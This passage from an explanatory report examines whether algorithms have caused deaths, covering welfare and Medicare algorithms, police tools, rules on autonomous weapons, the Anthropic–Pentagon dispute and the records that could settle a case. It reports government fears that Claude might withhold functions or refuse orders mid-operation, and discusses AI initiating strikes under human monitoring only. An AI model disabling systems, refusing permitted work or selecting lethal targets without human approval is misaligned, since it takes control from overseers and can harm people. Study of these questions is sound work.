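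The programme had about 8,800 participants in 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, says that roughly half of them faced cuts. The plaintiffs in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's case summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

Some of the cuts were errors. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, found that Arkansas's software had put one plaintiff in too mild a category, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). In another case, a human assessor wrongly recorded that a man with two amputations had no mobility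 problem because he could get around in a wheelchair.

The courts ruled against the state on narrower grounds. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs' hours of care. It agreed that they were suffering irreparable harm, including missed treatments, a higher risk of falls and worsening medical conditions. In May 2018 county judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule, because the public notice had not disclosed the change of method. A week later he ordered the department's lawyers to explain why it was not in contempt. Because his ruling was about the notice, he did not have to decide whether the algorithm gave people too little care to survive.

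The Arkansas findings do not seem to include any deaths. It would be a little surprising if the cuts had caused none, since a person nobody turns in bed gets pressure sores, which can kill if they become infected. But that is an inference from general facts, the weakest grade of evidence.

Washington, DC, introduced an algorithm for home care in 2018. Tina Smith Nelson, a supervising attorney at a legal service for the elderly there, told The Guardian that some clients "actually died, because their services were cut". More than 300 older people in the city had appealed against cuts. Nelson was in a position to know what care her clients had lost, but she was less well placed to know the medical cause of their deaths, and the article gives no client names, dates or records that anyone could check.

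Fries defends his algorithm by saying that it does not calculate how much care people need and only divides the available money as fairly as possible. If the budget was fixed, an hour taken from one person could go to another, so the algorithm might have changed who went without care rather than how many did. But Dobbs lost half of her help, even if those hours went to someone else. If someone in her position had died for lack of an aide, the cut would have been a but-for cause of the death even if it had saved another person.

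Officials also made some of the decisions, alongside the algorithm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that after Griffen's order, a federal official told Arkansas it could not go back to letting nurses decide. The state later adopted another assessment system, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over further cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

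### A late reinstatement in Indiana

The best-known American death of this kind is that of Omega Young, of Evansville, Indiana. She had cancer, and she lost her Medicaid after missing an appointment while she was in hospital. An administrative judge later ruled in her favour, and the state restored her benefits on March 2, 2009, the day after she died.

Indiana had given IBM a $1.3 billion contract to privatise and automate its welfare applications. Daily Kos (2009), citing the Indianapolis Star, says the share of food-stamp cases the state mishandled rose from 4.38% before IBM took over to 18.2% two years later. The governor cancelled the contract, and in 2019 the state's highest court held that IBM owed more than $70 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019). The lawsuit was about the contract, so the ruling did not depend on how Young died.

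Young's case meets the first half of Test 5 if a program closed her file, though a call-centre worker could have closed it under the same rule about missed appointments. It probably fails the second half. A press report quoted in Advance Indiana's *More On Daniels' Welfare Privatization* (2009) says the dispute was "never a matter of life and death" but of her quality of life, and her sister said Young knew she was going to die. A state senator who described what seems to be the same case also said the woman might have died anyway. The dates show how long the state took to correct its mistake, but not what caused her death.

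### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits while hiding income. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a person's total income for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. MiDAS would assign her $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have hidden $4,000.

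The program then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that certain answers produced a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply. Many people did not reply because the agency had sent the questions to an online account they no longer used. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the supposedly fraudulent amount, and collected the money from tax refunds and wages.

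The state switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state has since acknowledged that MiDAS was wrong in 93% of the cases that no person reviewed, and that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reviewed about 28,000 more cases that year and was reversing about 47.5% of them. These were probably the cases in which an employee had some part. If so, human involvement may have halved the error rate, though nearly half of those accusations were still wrong.

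There is far less evidence about deaths. Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016) reports that Mark Risk, a lawyer who represented accused claimants, said the false accusations had led to at least one suicide, though he did not name the person. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* reports that a couple of claimants had attempted suicide. The head of a university law clinic told The Guardian that the clinic added a suicide hotline to its list of contacts because he saw so much distress among claimants. This is believable testimony from people who met the claimants, but no coroner, court or auditor seems to have confirmed a death.

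The litigation over Michigan's alleged false accusations of unemployment fraud gave nobody a reason to look for a death, because the harm at issue was financial and a claimant could prove it with a bank statement. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes that harm as the seizure of pay, tax refunds and other assets. About 3,000 people shared $20 million, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

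### What Australia's Robodebt inquiry established

Australia made almost the same mistake on a larger scale, then held the kind of inquiry that Michigan never did. Under the Robodebt scheme, from 2015 to 2019, the government averaged people's yearly income from tax records over fortnights and demanded money from anyone whose benefit claims did not match. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

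A Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that she was confident these were not the only such deaths, but she gave no total.

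This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from Michigan. An official commission examined the government's files on two named men, with dates that linked the demands to their last months or hours. But it did not establish that either man would have lived without the debt, and perhaps no inquiry could, because suicide usually has several causes. The evidence supports a finding that the scheme contributed to the deaths, and contribution is a reasonable standard for an American inquiry too.

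In 2019 the responsible Australian department disclosed that 2,030 people had died after receiving an initial Robodebt letter between July 2016 and October 2018. This count alone does not show how many deaths the scheme caused, though some critics treated it as a death toll. Suppose 500,000 people had received letters. If four in every 1,000 of them would have died in that period anyway, 2,000 deaths would have been normal, and the figure would provide almost no evidence about the scheme's effects. If only two in 1,000 would have died anyway, about half the deaths would need explaining.

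### nH Predict and Medicare's private insurers

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. If an insurer's algorithm wrongly ended someone's care, a private company would have made the decision, but within a federal programme and with public money. This would count as government use of AI only under a broad definition.

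The disputed program is nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, who investigated it for the health news site STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The program predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer should have covered her for over three more weeks.

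Walter has since died, but nothing in the public account links her death to the decision, and the case is better evidence of delay. A hospital executive told Ross and Herman that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary" because dying patients can face an appeals process of up to two and a half years.

The main lawsuit is against UnitedHealth, the insurer that owns the program's developer, naviHealth. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken. According to ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No*, the lawsuit alleges that the program cut off Lokken's coverage when he was 91 and recovering from a fractured leg and ankle. Three of the plaintiffs named in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) are estates. That shows only that the patients have died, which is common among people who need nursing care in their eighties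 or nineties.

The plaintiffs can win without proving that anyone died because of a denial. The judge dismissed several claims but kept those for breach of contract, because the insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) proposes overpaid premiums as one measure of damages. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) deferred that question and required the company to hand over documents on how the program works and how staff used it.

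The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the program contributed, but managers who wanted more denials could have caused the same increase with or without it. The court also ordered the release of internal records on employees' pay and performance reviews from 2017 onwards, which may help distinguish between these explanations.

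The original complaint claimed that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that over 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 18 reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, since people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Some patients may have been too ill to appeal, and an investigator would most want to examine deaths among them.

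### Medicare's AI pilot of 2026

In January 2026 the federal government brought a similar process into traditional Medicare, which it runs itself. Under the pilot, called WISeR, doctors in six states are expected to get approval before providing certain treatments, and private companies use AI to assess the requests. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says licensed clinicians make every final denial, but it has declined to disclose how one supplier's algorithm works, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*.

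The digital-rights group EFF sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them denied more than it approved. One answer that should have taken three days took 83. The companies earn money from denials that are not reversed on appeal, and a poor quality score reduces their payments by only 5–10%.

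The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office adds that approvals at one hospital system in Washington state took an average of 15 to 20 days, while urgent approvals had previously taken one day. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for pain-relief injections.

Doctors' complaints in the released records describe patients crying in pain, but no report of a death has emerged. This is largely because the first year covers procedures such as knee surgery for arthritis and nerve stimulators, where a delay causes suffering but is seldom fatal. The risk of death could rise if cancer treatment and air ambulances are added, a possibility raised in a 2025 planning document.

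It is also uncertain how much of the delay is due to AI. Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio's requests, warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and would approve everything automatically for the time being. Ohio doctors were still complaining in March about requests that had gone unanswered for weeks. If automatic approval was still on, those delays came from administrative problems rather than a model's errors.

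### Police matches and Spain's risk scores

American police use facial recognition to compare a suspect's picture with a database of photographs, and some officers have arrested the person the software matched without checking much else. The Milwaukee Independent lists three men wrongly arrested after such matches: Robert Williams and Michael Oliver in Michigan, and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. By early 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight such arrests. Detroit police arrested one of the eight, Porcha Woodruff, when she was eight months pregnant, and she went to hospital with dehydration after her release.

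The Milwaukee article says that no confirmed death has resulted from a false match. It cites no source for this, but no public case seems to contradict it. Such a death could go unrecognized, since the Post also found that police often don't disclose using the software. If officers shot someone they were trying to arrest, they might write in their report only that they had identified a suspect.

In Spain, by contrast, there are deaths in which each victim had a risk score on file. Police there use a program called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the program rates the risk from negligible to extreme, and the rating guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the rating but accept it about 95% of the time, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation.

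According to the newspaper, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a mother of four in Madrid, as low risk after she reported a beating in January 2022. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. In a review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

Whether these 55 deaths show that the program fails depends on how many women get low ratings. If 85% of all women in the system were rated negligible or low, they would account for 56% of the killings, and their death rate would be less than a quarter of the rate for everyone else. The ratings would then be quite informative about risk. Police protection may also have prevented some killings of women with higher ratings.

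Hemid's score and her death are both on record, but it is not established that a higher rating would have brought enough protection to stop her husband. It plausibly would have, which makes her death a better candidate for Test 5 than any American case here. Still, her husband killed her, and the program contributed only through what the police did not do.

### Why the cause is harder to show than in a strike

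When someone in a home-care programme dies, investigators have to ask whether that person would have died anyway, a question that does not arise for the children at Minab. People who need an aide for eight hours a day are often old or seriously ill. Their death certificates may accurately record pneumonia or heart failure but omit that nobody came to turn them in bed.

A cut in care may also take months to do harm, whereas a missile kills within seconds or days. In the meantime, a daughter may give up her job to help, or a hospital may admit the patient and stabilize them for a while, and either would change the effect of the cut. The longer the gap, the more a government lawyer can point to other causes, some of which will be real.

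Several people and institutions also shape each decision. In Arkansas, the funding, the federal conditions, the vendor's coding and the assessor's answers all helped determine how many hours of care each person received. If someone had died because the program left out cerebral palsy, the death would clearly be attributable to the algorithm. A death would have more to do with the budget if the program had worked as designed and the hours were still too few.

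When someone dies after a wrongful cut to their care hours, investigators also lose the best witness to what went wrong. A survivor can describe the cut in court, but after a death investigators have to rely on relatives, who may never have known that a program set the hours. No agency has to report such deaths to an incident database.

### How to count the deaths

Researchers can estimate how many deaths an algorithm caused, without identifying which ones, by comparing the number of deaths that occurred with the number expected without it. Economists have used this kind of comparison to study Medicaid as a whole. In *Medicaid and Mortality*, Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2021) linked survey answers to federal death records and found that expanding Medicaid reduced deaths among poor adults aged 55 to 64 by about 9%. Losing public health coverage therefore probably kills some people, and researchers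 can detect this effect with the right records.

To do the same for an algorithm, researchers would need each person's score, their benefits before and after the decision, the date of the decision, the result of any appeal, and the date and cause of any death. They would need the same records for people who kept their benefits. Some of this information exists. The Arkansas Department of Human Services lists death as one reason for not reassessing a client, so it knew about at least some of the deaths.

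Simply comparing death rates in the two groups would mislead, because the algorithm is supposed to give fewer hours to healthier people. It would be better to compare people whose scores put them just on either side of a cutoff. In Arkansas, a single point for a recent fever could change a person's hours for the whole year. People separated by that point were nearly the same in health but received very different amounts of care, so a difference in their death rates would be hard to explain by anything other than the care.

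The small number of people in the programme also makes extra deaths hard to detect. Suppose 4,000 people had their hours cut and 4,000 comparable people did not, and that 10% of the second group died within a year. If the cuts raised the risk of death by a tenth, there would be 440 deaths in the first group and 400 in the second. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven, so the 40 extra deaths could easily be missed. Detecting an increase of that size reliably would require nearly 15,000 people in each group, more than Arkansas had in the whole programme. If the cuts raised the risk by a quarter, there would be 100 extra deaths, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

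If a count found 440 deaths where 400 were expected, about one in eleven would be due to the cuts, but the count could not show which ones. It would therefore satisfy Test 5 for the programme but not for any individual in it. Similarly, faster targeting in Gaza may have killed people whom nobody can identify.

The Medicare pilot is the easiest place to try this. It began on a known date in six states, doctors elsewhere kept the old rules, and Medicare already records when its members die. Few of the first treatments it covers are urgent, so for now researchers would learn more from hospital admissions and opioid prescriptions than from deaths. One critic quoted by Raw Story doubts that officials know how they will tell whether the pilot is helping or hurting patients. If CMS adds cancer care, it should first decide what increase in deaths would make it stop.

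## The rules on lethal autonomy and where each draws its line

Rules on autonomous weapons are also meant to define in advance what would be unacceptable, but they limit what a machine may decide rather than setting a number of deaths. One way to compare them is to ask whether a death could meet one of Tests 1 to 4 even if everyone followed the rule.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch complained that the Pentagon had copied the phrase from the 2012 version and missed a chance to make it clearer. There is a practical case for leaving the term undefined, since no fixed amount of judgment would suit both a planner choosing a building, who may have days, and a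 sailor supervising a Phalanx gun, who has seconds. But with no minimum, officials could decide that it is enough for a person to switch the weapon on.

According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS was describing the 2012 version, but the 2023 text is the same on both points.

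The department instead requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon goes into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research must also approve the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

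At the first stage, these officials check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or request operator input. They also check that the design accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. At the second stage, they look for realistic tests, trained operators, a completed legal review and a way to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithm or intended targets take it outside the original approval.

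Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, and those that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The exemptions for supervised weapons apply only when the weapon fires at "materiel", meaning equipment. A sentry gun that picked out people would need the full review even with an operator watching it.

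If the current directive had existed in 2003, it would apparently have exempted a Patriot battery operating in automatic mode to defend a base against missiles. Lieutenant White's death would have counted as an "unintended engagement", the department's term for force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Designers must reduce the risk of such events to an acceptable level, but the department says this does not require eliminating all risk by never firing. A death can therefore meet Test 1 even if no one broke the directive.

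A death could meet Test 2 without anyone breaking the rule. The senior officials might have approved the weapon, or the deputy secretary of defence might have waived the review because of an urgent military need. Putting the weapon into service without approval would break the rule, as would using it in a way its approval did not cover. The line is procedural, and outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone has crossed it.

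### Why planning software falls outside it

Maven apparently falls outside the directive because it is not itself a weapon. The directive also excludes mines, cyber tools and unarmed vehicles.

Even if officials treated Maven as part of a weapon under the directive, it would probably be exempt from senior review. The department says a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, point them out to operators and rank the ones selected, provided an operator still chooses the target.

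Other duties would still apply, because semi-autonomous weapons need realistic testing, data sources that staff can audit, and displays that show which tasks the operator performs and which the system performs. The display requirement is meant to prevent the kind of misplaced trust that officials described at Minab and that Test 4 covers.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that committed it to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy also directed officials to write permission for any lawful use into AI contracts.

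President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. In early December, the 2023 version still seemed to be the latest one available to the public. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the rules may never be published.

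The memorandum asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This wording doesn't require human judgment about each attack. If a general lawfully authorised a drone to find and destroy vehicles in a valley, the drone would meet this standard even though nobody had chosen any of the vehicles. The White House also wants AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. A person on the loop could do both. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's commentary, says the update could radically change the American approach. Just Security argued in July for a modest revision of the definitions instead.

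The US military approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The 2018 edition is still the latest one available to the public. The revision predicts a move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", and it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

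An officer who only monitors has not approved anything. If software picked a building and launched a missile at it unless someone objected, the resulting deaths would be much closer to Test 2 than to Test 3. This arrangement would also be hard to classify under the directive, because the software and the missile each appear exempt when considered separately. The planning software is not a weapon, and a missile that flies to given coordinates normally counts as semi-autonomous. But a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets an operator has selected, and no operator would have selected the building.

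The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is more than the directive requires. The statement describes present practice, which officials could change without breaking any published rule.

The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. On September 30 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered staff to prepare an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day the Army told its staff to speed up work in several areas, including "autonomous fires", for fiscal year 2028.

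Fewer people work on the safeguards. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office responsible for teaching those principles had filled three of its ten posts, KJZZ reports. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The principles are set out only in a memo, so a project that ignores them has not necessarily broken a rule.

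### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit through its contract. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A $200 million contract followed in July. In September 2025 the department insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

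In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. The press reported in February that the forces had used Claude in the raid, through Palantir's software. No public account seems to establish what Claude did in the raid, so the reports are evidence only that the forces used it.

The argument became public that month. Hegseth said Anthropic had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Dario Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

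On March 4, Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices designating it a supply-chain risk, each under a separate law. Congress wrote these laws to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, says no American company had publicly received the label under them before.

The government's main argument is that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, put it. Government lawyers also warned that the restrictions could leave commanders unsure what Claude would do and might even disable a system during an operation. Commanders would have good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order during a battle.

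Amodei mainly argues that today's AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and says his two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas". In court, Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its public views on AI safety. The government replies that it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms.

Each side has won one of the two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

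The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the military needed. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not dispute the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

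The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar its contractors from using it in department work, but other agencies may still buy it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court seems not to have decided on the request by early December.

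The White House has turned its position into general policy. In NSPM-11, it told agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or materially alter an AI system that American forces depend on, and ordered them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon matters less for deaths like those at Minab than the publicity suggests. Anthropic's limit on weapons closely matches Test 2, but it allows the military to use Claude to summarise intelligence or rank targets for an officer who then approves the strike. That is why Amodei could say after Minab that he thought the military had kept to the company's principle. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" standard allows the same work. The two sides disagree about a kind of weapon that, on the public evidence, US forces have not yet used to kill anyone.

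### What Congress has done

Congress could put either side's position into law, but so far it has mostly asked for information. One law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. Another requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

Members of Congress have gone furthest on nuclear weapons. A bipartisan 2023 bill would have barred federal funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it, but in late 2024 it adopted a statement of policy that using nuclear weapons should require positive human action. No equivalent exists for conventional strikes, which number in the thousands in a war like the one in Iran.

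The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is mainly about organisation. According to the National Law Review, Section 917 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. The House had no matching provision. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants would limit attacks, but only those by autonomous weapons.

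### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

Partly for this reason, supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. It passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a call to negotiate an instrument, with 163 states in favour. These resolutions are not binding, but they show what most governments want.

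A group of government experts within the CCW has been drafting a text known as the rolling text. Versions from 2024 and 2025 describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The definition is close to the Pentagon's, and "context-appropriate" is almost as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in Directive 3000.09.

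The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with this work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The meeting ended early on November 21 with a compromise. The experts have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have a task and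 a deadline, but any government that objected in November can object again in 2028.

### The arguments over a treaty

The case for a ban starts from Heyns's point that whoever launches an autonomous weapon does not decide whom it will attack. No person considers the individual who is about to die, and afterwards it may be hard to show that anyone knew enough to be guilty of a crime. The ICRC wants to forbid autonomous weapons that directly target people, along with any whose behaviour is unpredictable.

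A ban on targeting people would cover the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, where the drones were meant to kill whatever they saw. It might not cover the drone at Zaporizhzhia, which was apparently built to attack objects rather than people. A rule against unpredictable weapons might cover that drone, but governments would first have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be. That is especially hard when the weapon uses a trained model on an unfamiliar battlefield.

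Others would keep autonomous weapons legal but limit their use, for example to a certain area, length of time or kind of target, with someone able to stop the attack. This is easier to reconcile with air defence, where waiting for approval can get a whole crew killed. Such limits can also be combined with a partial ban, as the ICRC proposes. It would forbid some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others in this way. The Pentagon already requires a weapon to keep within the time and area its commander intended. A specific limit such as "no more than one hour, and never in a town" would be far easier to enforce than "context-appropriate" control, but that is probably why governments find the vaguer phrase easier to accept.

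The United States has long argued that a new treaty is unnecessary because the law of war already covers every weapon. In NSPM-11, the White House adds that AI can make operations more precise and spare civilians, and that America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. On this view, a treaty would take useful weapons away from only the states that honor it. Compliance would also be hard to check, because wreckage may not show whether an operator was in control, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

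The argument from existing law is strongest in a case like Minab. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to that strike, because a person approved it. But lawyers can already argue that the United States failed in its duty to take precautions. The argument is weaker for Test 2, because the law of war judges people by what they knew and chose, and someone who launches an autonomous weapon may have chosen very little.

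The claim about precision may be true, but the Pentagon has not published the evidence, and Shabibi's study of Somalia could not settle it. The worry about adversaries is harder to answer because Russia opposed the binding rules and has apparently used the weapons.

Still, if a human really is always in the loop, a treaty requiring one would change almost nothing for American forces today. The US objection makes more sense as a wish to keep other options open, and the April doctrine describes fairly plainly what they might be.

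The table compares the rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026. Only the general law of war applies to deaths under all four tests, and it applies whether or not software was involved.

| Rule | Test 1: automatic fire | Test 2: machine-selected target | Test 3: machine-proposed target | Test 4: reliance on software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed; supervised defence against equipment needs no senior review | Allowed with senior approval or a waiver | Allowed; planning software is outside the directive | No rule for planning software; weapons need testing, training and clear displays |
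| Anthropic's two limits | No bearing unless the weapon uses Claude | Forbids using Claude in fully autonomous weapons | Allowed | No limit |
| Law of war, the limit under "all lawful uses" | Allowed if the attack is lawful | Allowed if the attack is lawful | Allowed if the attack is lawful | Forbidden if it means skipping a feasible precaution |
| ICRC's proposed treaty | Restricted; banned if unpredictable or aimed directly at people | Restricted; banned if unpredictable or aimed directly at people | Not covered | Not covered |
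| CCW talks | No binding rule yet | No binding rule yet | Outside the draft definition | Outside the draft definition |

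## Records and incident registers that could settle a case

American rules permit most of the deaths that Tests 1 to 4 describe, so such a death could happen without any violation to report. To find out whether a particular death depended on software, an investigator would have to check the records of that strike, and the military holds nearly all of them.

### The records that would decide it

| Record | What it would settle | Who holds it | Can the public get it? |
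|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the target nomination | Whether a person or a program first proposed the target, and when | The regional command and intelligence agencies | Not while it is classified |
| Software version and output | What the software recommended, and from which data | The command; perhaps the contractor | No |
| What the reviewer saw, and for how long | Whether the reviewer had any evidence besides the recommendation | The command, in access logs and testimony | Rarely; the Vincennes report is an exception |
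| Overrides | How often reviewers rejected the software's proposals | The command, if it counts them | No |
| Weapon mode | Whether the weapon could fire or choose a target without approval | The unit and its service | Sometimes, in an accident report |
| Later investigation | How officials reconciled the other records | The command and the defence secretary's office | Sometimes, in a redacted copy after a lawsuit |

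In some cases, a single entry would settle much of the question, such as one showing which mode the USS El Paso's Phalanx gun was in, or when and where Maven made its detection at Barisha.

Settling the Minab case would also require knowing what the first day's target list would have looked like without Maven, because people had put the site in the database before Maven recommended it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list had room for 1,000 targets, and that the staff ranked the site 1,300th and Maven ranked it 700th. Maven's ranking would then be a but-for cause of an attack on that day, though without it the military might still have attacked the site later in the week, when the school could have been empty. If both rankings put the site in the first 1,000, Maven's recommendation made no difference.

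If the staff never made their own ranking, investigators could give the saved data to planners who had not seen Maven's list and ask them to rank the sites by hand. They could also rerun Maven with the record corrected to say "school" and check whether the site would have dropped off the list. That would require the version of the software used in February, and Palantir has reportedly changed the software since. Rerunning a language model is less reliable because the same question can produce different answers, so for any part Claude played, investigators would need the text it generated at the time.

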